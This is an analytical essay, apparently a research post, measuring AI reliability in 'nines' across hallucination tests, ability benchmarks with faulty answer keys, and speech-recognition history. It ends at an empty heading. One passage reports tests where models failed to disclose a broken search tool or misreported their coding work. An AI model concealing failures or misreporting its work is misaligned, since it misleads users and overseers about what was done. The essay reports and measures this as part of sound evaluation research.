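Large models make almost no spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often unseen birthdays come up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample of text belong to people who appear in it only once, about 20% of the birthdays in the next batch will belong to people who weren't in the sample. A pretrained model that imitates the text faithfully will write about such people as often as the text does, and will have to make up the dates.

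The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. With a billion examples and an s of 20%, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some method achieves an error rate very close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

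This error floor applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it would no longer imitate the text it learned from, but that wouldn't matter to its users. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination rates often don't fall with each new generation because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train models to do well on these benchmarks train them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

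"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

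OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, and the comparison shows how much the scoring matters.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −51 | −4 |

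For every 100 questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong answers than the older one. It therefore looks slightly worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

### How far the explanation goes

The mathematics is sound but applies to a narrow case. The main bound concerns facts with no pattern, each with one correct answer, whereas many hallucinations are about things a model could have worked out or looked up. Kalai and colleagues also treat all errors as equally serious and leave out questions whose answers depend on what the user meant. They accept that web search reduces hallucinations, but point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

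*Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination*, or *Innovation* (2026), raises a more basic objection to Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theory, which defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text might contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct new one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting the researcher decide which statements count as errors. It also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, which the 2024 theory left out.

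The argument about benchmarks has less support than the argument about pretraining. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, which is obvious once stated, and shows that this scoring is common. But it reports no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules to measure the difference. Benchmarks also used this scoring when OpenAI trained o1, so the scoring alone can't explain why o3 guessed so much more. A fuller explanation would need to show that OpenAI gave such scores more weight when training o3, or that more training of the same kind had a larger effect.

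There is some evidence that post-training can damage the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the two matched less closely after reinforcement learning. The example of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that the damage isn't permanent.

### OpenAI's models after GPT-5

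OpenAI tested its models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access to check the answers. Aigazine reports the results for the reasoning version of each model.

| Model | Released | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
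| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Hallucination rates rose with GPT-5.1 and then fell below GPT-5's level. The gain was 0.14 nines per claim and 0.10 nines per answer over the four months from GPT-5, but 0.27 and 0.18 nines over the single month from GPT-5.1. In a series this short, the measured gain depends heavily on the choice of starting model.

The series then breaks off, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its safety evaluations. OpenAI brought hallucination tests back for GPT-5.5, but used conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's factual errors. Error rates on such conversations are far higher than in normal use, so the results can't be added to the earlier series.

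Testing on flagged conversations also tends to overstate a new model's improvement. If two models each fail 5% of questions but not the same 5%, the newer one will do much better on a test made up of the older one's failures. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026) makes this point, and still finds GPT-5.5's results unimpressive in one respect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. A 3% reduction in the error rate is a gain of 0.01 nines. Something similar happened with o3, except that GPT-5.5's extra claims came from longer or more detailed answers.

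The faster models that answer most ChatGPT questions improved more. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Those are gains of 0.32 and 0.20 nines per claim, but the GPT-5.5 results suggest that the gain per answer could be much smaller.

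OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include the flagged-conversation test again. The Astra card describes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol made. Both cards warn that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because OpenAI changes its data and graders. Multiplying the improvements from one card to the next therefore doesn't give a valid long-term trend.

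Rates of narrower kinds of false statement can fall much faster. The GPT-6 Astra card also describes a test in which a model is given a task that needs web search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later. That is a gain of one nine between consecutive models, though the test was very simple and omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI uses to discourage such behaviour. On coding tasks chosen to lead models to misreport their work, the difference was fourfold, or 0.6 nines.

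### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025, allows comparisons between companies. Its difficult questions cover subjects including law, health, business and software. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

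By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a score of 33, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In its last results before the test changed, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. The best score rose by roughly 40 points in under a year.

The net score and the share of right answers together give the share of wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, so it got 37% wrong and left about 6% unanswered or partly answered. It had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, yet it gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy wasn't among the three highest, so it got at most 65% right and therefore at most 21% wrong. That is a gain of at least 0.25 nines in four to five months.

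Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the old version of the test, at 1%. A model with very little knowledge can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question.

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions can't be compared directly. But the new results show how differently today's leading models behave when unsure. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

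| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon made less than a quarter as many errors. Fable 5.1 attempted 27 more questions in every 100 and got about 9 more right and 17 more wrong, a pattern similar to that seen with o1 and o3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, 4% against 11%, but it finished outside the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

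Memorised test questions probably don't explain these results. Across 86 models, net scores on Artificial Analysis's public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest improvement for Claude, but they provide no figures that can be converted into nines. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. The tests covered both factual errors and false statements about the material in a prompt.

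### Unsupported claims in summaries

The longest-running test of hallucination in summaries is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles with a harder set because the top models' scores had become too close together. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, the collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, with longer and more complex texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance.

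CodingFleet lists hallucination rates on the new articles of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing these with rates from the old leaderboard could easily make newer models seem to be getting worse, because the new articles are harder. Measuring a trend on the new articles would require results for successive models of similar size from the same company.

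The ranking shows that summarising and recall are separate skills. A small model had the lowest hallucination rate of those CodingFleet compared, and Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher rate than GPT-5.5 on summaries but a better net score on AA-Omniscience. Extra reasoning might increase hallucination in summaries in particular, if it leads a model to add conclusions that the article doesn't contain. OpenAI found that GPT-5 hallucinated less when reasoning, so CodingFleet's two- to threefold penalty for reasoning is unlikely to apply to every kind of task.

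### Was the 2025 reversal permanent?

The rise in PersonQA hallucinations was real, because OpenAI ran the same test on all three models. It happened largely because o3 attempted more questions than o1, and there is no sign that o3 had less factual knowledge. Training models to reason does not have to cause such a rise. Four months later, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions on SimpleQA and made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, another small reasoning model.

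The reversal is best described as a temporary setback, though its cause can return. GPT-5.5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, as o3 had a year earlier. A company that rewards complete and confident answers will probably keep getting more guesses unless it also penalises wrong ones. Hallucination rates can therefore rise in any generation, even as models learn more.

### Nines per year

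The table converts the comparisons that used the same test for both models. "Not right" counts declined questions as failures along with wrong answers.

| Test and measure | Models compared | Change | Nines gained | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, wrong | o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 75% to 26% | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| SimpleQA, wrong among attempted | the same | 76% to 54% | 0.15 | 0.4 |
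| SimpleQA, not right | the same | 76% to 78% | −0.01 | about 0 |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, wrong claims | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 1.1% to 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, answers with a major error | the same | 7.3% to 5.8% | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 37% to 21% or less | at least 0.25 | at least 0.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, not right | most accurate model, spring and autumn 2026 | 43% to 33% | 0.12 | 0.3 |

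Without the two "not right" rows, the estimates for how long a nine would take range from about nine months to a little over three years. METR's curve implies 15 to 20 months, which is inside that range, but so are many other values. Each row compares only two points, four or five months apart, and none covers even half a nine. OpenAI's re-test of o4-mini on SimpleQA also suggests how noisy the measurements are, since the model's error rate was 79% in the April 2025 system card and 75% in the later comparison.

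The ChatGPT-style prompts come closest to testing the later nines, since the error rate per claim on them was already near 1%. Progress was slower on these prompts than on the two tests where models began with many wrong answers and could cut them quickly by declining to answer more often. One four-month comparison, in which the error rate rose partway through, is not enough to show that the second nine takes longer than the first.

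Declining to answer can legitimately add nines if the user only needs to avoid false answers. A perfectly calibrated model that answered only when it was at least 99% sure would be wrong on at most 1% of the questions it attempted. Its usefulness would depend on how many questions it still answered and whether it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Princeton study of agents found no improvement on GAIA in the ability to tell them apart. An agent that declines a task has still failed to do it, so gpt-5-thinking-mini's 0.46 nines on SimpleQA would not count in a measure of completed work.

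## Do benchmark errors shrink at a steady rate?

Benchmarks of ability have longer records than hallucination tests, which change so often that most comparisons on them span only a few months. On two of the best-known recent ability benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, the failure rate has fallen fast, but most of that progress was at accuracies below 90%, the first nine. On older benchmarks, error rates took longer to halve once they had fallen to somewhere between 4% and 14%. Mistakes in the answer keys explain much of that slowdown, and they make it hard to tell how fast models gain the second and third nines.

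### Scores redrawn as nines

On a chart of scores, the first nine takes up 90% of the height, the second 9% and the third 0.9%, so the curve flattens out near the top even if nines are added at a steady pace. On a plot of the logarithm of the failure rate, each nine takes up the same height, and a steady pace appears as a straight line.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives the best score in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 Pro's score, and *AI benchmarks*, a results page from There's AI For That, gives GPT-5.5's. Mowshowitz quotes the latest score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

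| Date | Model | Score | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.01 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.34 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.82 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 4.2% | 1.38 |

The best score rose by 31 percentage points in just over four months up to April 2026, then by only 11 points in the next seven months. The slowdown is smaller when measured in nines. The two gains were 0.49 and 0.55 nines, so the time per nine rose from about nine months to about a year.

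Even that milder slowdown may be due to chance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the hidden test set has 120 tasks, so a score of 95.8% means about five failures. If there had been only three, the pace would have stayed almost exactly steady.

The scores also come from models run at very different costs per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task and GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% for $15.72. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that the final percentage points still took disproportionate resources. Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine would give the same impression, because each nine adds fewer percentage points than the last.

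AI models have not yet reached their first nine, or 90% accuracy, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects. The best score was 8% when *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% with tools. Reliability therefore rose from 0.04 to 0.59 nines in about 22 months. The odds of failure fell 33-fold, a rate of tenfold every 14 to 15 months, which is close to the pace that METR's curve implies.

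Some of the gain comes from the tools. A summary of an Anthropic system card, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, a difference of 0.09 nines. Refusals also affect scores, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in an independent test.

Some headline scores do not convert into nines. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, the score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. A model that completes a level in 100 actions when a person needed 10 scores 1% on that level (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score also depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning. If these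 scores were misread as success rates, the same model would appear to have 0.4 nines with the standard software and 3 with the other.

New benchmarks keep attention on the first nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others resolved none, so the best score was 0.01 nines.

### Where halving slowed on older benchmarks

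ImageNet has the clearest long record. In its annual competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five guesses. The competition published these failure rates for the winners.

| Year | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.55 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.59 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.79 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.93 |
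| 2014 | 6.7% | 1.17 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 1.45 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 1.52 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 1.65 |

From 2011 to 2015, after neural networks took over, the failure rate halved about every 17 months. From 2015 until the competition ended in 2017, it took about three years to halve.

Progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, slowed at a higher failure rate. GPT-3 got 56% of the questions wrong in 2020 and GPT-4 got 14% wrong in March 2023, so errors halved roughly every 15 months. By OpenAI's figures, o1 still got about 8% wrong in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

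GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems from 2021, followed the same course. The best early models got more than half of the problems wrong, and GPT-4 got 8% wrong in 2023. In early 2025, leading models were still getting about 5% wrong, according to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

### Wrong answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items where a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, and five people then looked at each one. If fewer than three agreed with the original label, the label counted as an error. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the items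 the algorithm did not flag.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of the test's questions are faulty because they are unclear, have several right answers or none, or have the wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the ones without errors.

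Newer and harder tests have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

The last column of the table gives the reliability that a perfect system would appear to have if it failed every faulty item.

| Test set | Faulty items | Apparent nines of a perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | 2.8 |
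| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.54% | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 6.5% | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (sample of 300) | 9% | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (99 physics questions) | 16% | 0.8 |

Errors like these can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and models always fail them, while the failure rate on the rest starts at 20% and halves every year. The measured failure rate falls from 24% to 14.5% after one year, 9.8% after two and 7.4% after three. The first year's gain is 0.22 nines and the third year's is 0.12, although the models improved just as fast in both.

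Models can get error rates below these limits because they pass many faulty questions. ImageNet's winners got below 5.8% partly because they had five guesses per image. On an ambiguous question, a model may choose the same reading as the person who wrote the answer key. It may also have learned the key's mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse on those images once the labels were corrected. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones, possibly because they had memorised the faulty ones.

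Memorisation can inflate scores on sound questions too. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on new problems written to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, though the leading models showed little sign of memorising.

Humanity's Last Exam may be nearing the limit of what it can measure before models reach 90% accuracy, the first nine. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions. The experts passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the explanation of the answer) and could not settle the other 689. Models scored roughly 8 to 11 percentage points higher on the text-only questions after the corrections.

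As a rough estimate from these results, a perfect model would score only about 80% on the original exam, or 0.7 nines. Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 74.2%. The size of the gains implies that the reviewers changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only set. On that quarter, models scored 8% to 20% with the original key and 43% to 52% with the corrected one, so the original key accepted only about 30% of right answers there. The true limit could be higher, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the new key towards the answers models give.

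Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes a cleaned version of the exam for researchers to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The cleaned version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores will not continue the original series.

### Failures that remain after cleaning

If wrong answer keys were the whole explanation, good models would make no errors on a clean test. Vendrow and colleagues checked this on samples from fifteen old benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. They then removed badly written questions and corrected errors in the answer keys.

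Cleaning the benchmarks made the models look much more reliable. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the average model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6%, a gain of 0.6 nines with no change in the models. On GSM8K it fell from 3.4% to 1.9%.

Models still made real errors on the cleaned sets. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen, but it missed 2 of 274 questions on GSM8K and 5 of 195 on a test of what pronouns refer to. Some errors followed odd patterns. When the exact answer to a division problem was a prime number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up to the next whole number 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first more than 85% of the time.

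Those models are now nearly two years old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested current models on 544 simple prompts about counting, spelling, reading charts and similar skills. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the team kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved its first prompt. A further audit for ambiguity and wrong answers removed 115 of the remaining 251 families, almost half, even though the team had set out to write simple, clear questions.

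With six runs per prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 97.8% of the time (1.66 nines) and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 93.4% of the time (1.18 nines). These figures understate reliability on everyday questions, because the team used only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without tools got 91% of the first prompts right, though they tended to fail on different kinds of question.

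GPT-6.2 Astra failed 73 of its 3,264 runs, and almost all of those failures were on about a dozen prompts that it nearly always got wrong. On the 160 prompts about arithmetic and manipulating symbols, its published score works out to one failure in 960 runs, or about three nines. But 5 of the 51 families about images included a prompt that it failed at least half the time. A single figure for "simple questions" therefore combines a skill on which the model may already have three nines with one on which it has fewer than two.

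### Too few questions for the third nine

Few benchmarks stay in use long enough to measure later nines. Vendrow and colleagues describe the usual life cycle. Researchers create a test on which models score below 50%, and scores rise until they level off at around 90% to 95%. The field then attributes the remaining errors to bad questions and moves on to a harder test. After that, developers have little reason to fix the last failures, and nobody records how long fixing them takes.

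Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning the top five models' scores were too close together to rank them reliably. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, though only four benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with larger test sets resisted saturation better. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a test. Retiring a saturated test makes sense for ranking models, but it ends the record of error rates just as scores start to rise from 90% toward 99%, the second nine.

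Most tests also have too few tasks. The table gives the number of independent tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rates to tell apart | Tasks for each model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | about 100 | 10 and 1 |
| 99% and 99.9% | about 1,060 | 11 and 1 |
| 99.9% and 99.99% | about 10,700 | 11 and 1 |

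Measuring each further nine requires ten times as many tasks and an answer key with a tenth of the error rate. To tell 99% reliability from 99.9%, a benchmark needs well under 0.1% of its questions to be faulty. ARC-AGI-2's 120 hidden tasks, METR's 228 and the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems are too few. Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU have enough questions, but far too many of them are faulty.

Running the same tasks many times helps measure only random slips. GPT-6.2 Astra's 960 runs on arithmetic and symbols covered 160 different prompts, so they are weak evidence of what share of new prompts it would always fail. Programs can generate thousands of questions with correct answers. Vendrow and colleagues examined three logic tests made this way and found no errors in two of them. But generated questions are much more alike than real tasks are.

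### Faster progress since the first reasoning models

Researchers can track progress for longer than any one benchmark allows by combining several into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each kind predicted later results.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fitted the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Developers also began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same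 time, making it hard to tell which change mattered most.

The mathematics index measures ability in log-odds, so if the pace of improvement doubles or triples, the odds of failure fall tenfold in a half or a third of the time. The time per nine was therefore probably not constant over the whole period, even if it was steady before and after the change of pace. The index provides less evidence about later nines, because it adds harder tests as models improve, and the models have not yet reached the first nine on those tests.

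Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for these conditions. Epoch also warns that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

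Progress can be slow even where answers are easy to check. *Pre-Flight* (2026) tests knowledge of aviation operations with 300 questions. The best score rose from the mid-60s to the low 70s in 2024, then gained about eight points to reach 82.7% by June 2026. Experts get roughly 95%. Measured in nines, the pace barely changed, at about 0.14 in 2024 and 0.11 a year since, though *Pre-Flight* describes it as a slowdown. The comparison is rough because scores from before mid-2025 partly come from an older version of the test. At those rates, a nine takes seven to nine years, the same range that Mertens and colleagues estimated for office tasks.

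## What happened to the last errors in speech recognition?

Researchers were measuring speech recognition errors decades before today's language models existed. On recorded telephone calls, the best published error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021, a tenfold drop, so one nine took 26 years. Errors fell quickly in the late 1990s, hardly at all in the later 2000s, and quickly again once neural networks became the standard method. Progress on the main tests then slowed sharply, partly because many of the remaining errors were mistakes in the tests. Commercial systems still got several times as many words wrong on everyday conversations.

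### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate. *ASR Metrics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript that a person prepared by listening. NIST has run public tests of speech recognition for decades.

Suppose a patient says "please tell the nurse I will be there at ten", and the system writes "please tell a nurse that I will be there ten". The system got one word wrong, added one and left one out. The patient said ten words, so the word error rate is 30%. If the system's only error had been to change "ten" to "two", the rate would have been 10%, although the mistake would have mattered more.

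A longer sentence is more likely to contain an error, just as a task with more steps is. At a 5% word error rate, about 40% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

### From 43% to 4.3%

The longest record of error rates comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that a strong system got 43% of words wrong in 1995, Cambridge University got 19.3% wrong in 2000, and IBM got 15.2% wrong in 2004. *WER are we*, a public list of record-low error rates, covers most of the later results. It also covers LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings with a "clean" test and a harder one called "other".

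The table shows how long errors took to halve in each period. The 2026 figure is the lower end of the 1.5% to 2% range given in Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*.

| Test | Period | Word error rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (different test calls) | 1995 to 2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4 years |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 2000 to 2013 | 19.3% to 11.5% | 17 years |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 2013 to 2017 | 11.5% to 5.1% | 3.5 years |
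| Switchboard, 2000 test | 2017 to 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 16 years |
| LibriSpeech clean | 2015 to 2019 | 5.5% to 2.0% | 3 years |
| LibriSpeech clean | 2019 to 2021 | 2.0% to 1.8% | 10 years |
| LibriSpeech clean | 2021 to 2026 | 1.8% to 1.5% | 18 years |
| LibriSpeech other | 2015 to 2019 | 14.0% to 4.1% | 2.6 years |
| LibriSpeech other | 2019 to 2021 | 4.1% to 2.9% | 3 years |

Recognition of other kinds of speech improved at a similar pace in the 1990s. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news in NIST's tests fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. At that pace, the error rate would halve in just under four years.

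The slowdown on telephone speech probably began nearer 2004 than 2000. IBM's 15.2% error rate in 2004 came from a newer, harder test than the one used in 2000. IBM's 2017 system had an error rate of 5.5% on the 2000 test and 7.7% on the 2004 test. If the same ratio held for the 2004 system, its error rate on the 2000 test would have been about 11%, roughly level with the best result in 2013. By this rough estimate, errors halved in about five years up to 2004 and then stopped falling for nearly a decade, although some of the later systems had less speech to learn from. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, its English tests switched from telephone calls to meetings in 2005, so its telephone results end at about the time the plateau begins.

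The plateau ended after researchers showed in 2011 that deep neural networks recognised speech sounds much better than the older statistical models. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) also credits large collections of transcribed speech and faster graphics processors. Errors on Switchboard then halved about every three and a half years until 2017.

The slowdown on LibriSpeech looks different because it affected the two tests unequally. From 2019 to 2021, the error rate fell by only a tenth on the clean test but by nearly a third on the harder one. Systems were still improving, but the clean test had few errors left that better recognition could remove.

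### How good are human transcribers?

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its system could transcribe conversation as accurately as people. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured human accuracy for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* by slipping the 2000 test into a transcription company's weekly work for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. Measured against the reference transcripts, the professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. The error rates for Microsoft's system were 5.8% and 11.0%.

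IBM disputed the claim a few months later. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers work on the same calls and a senior colleague check the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system was close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but well behind on CallHome, at 10.3%. The Switchboard test favoured machines because 36 of its 40 speakers appeared in the training data.

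Microsoft's next system reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard in August 2017. But researchers had long put the human error rate at 4%, a figure that Xiong and colleagues traced to a personal communication. By that standard, even the 2021 record of 4.3% fell short. The date of human parity depends on which transcribers the machines are compared with. In 2015, IBM's researchers extrapolated from past progress and expected machines to match people within a decade. Machines reached 5.1% about two years later, so the forecast was too cautious if that was the target.

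Human scores vary so much because transcribers disagree about what they hear. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 4.1% to 4.5% disagreement between extremely careful transcripts and 9.6% between quick ones. Many disagreements involve unimportant words. The most common substitutions by IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard involved "oh" and hesitation sounds, followed by "was" and "is". A system can score below the disagreement rate by learning the conventions behind the reference transcripts, but its score is then a less useful measure of how well it recognises speech.

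### Errors in the reference transcripts

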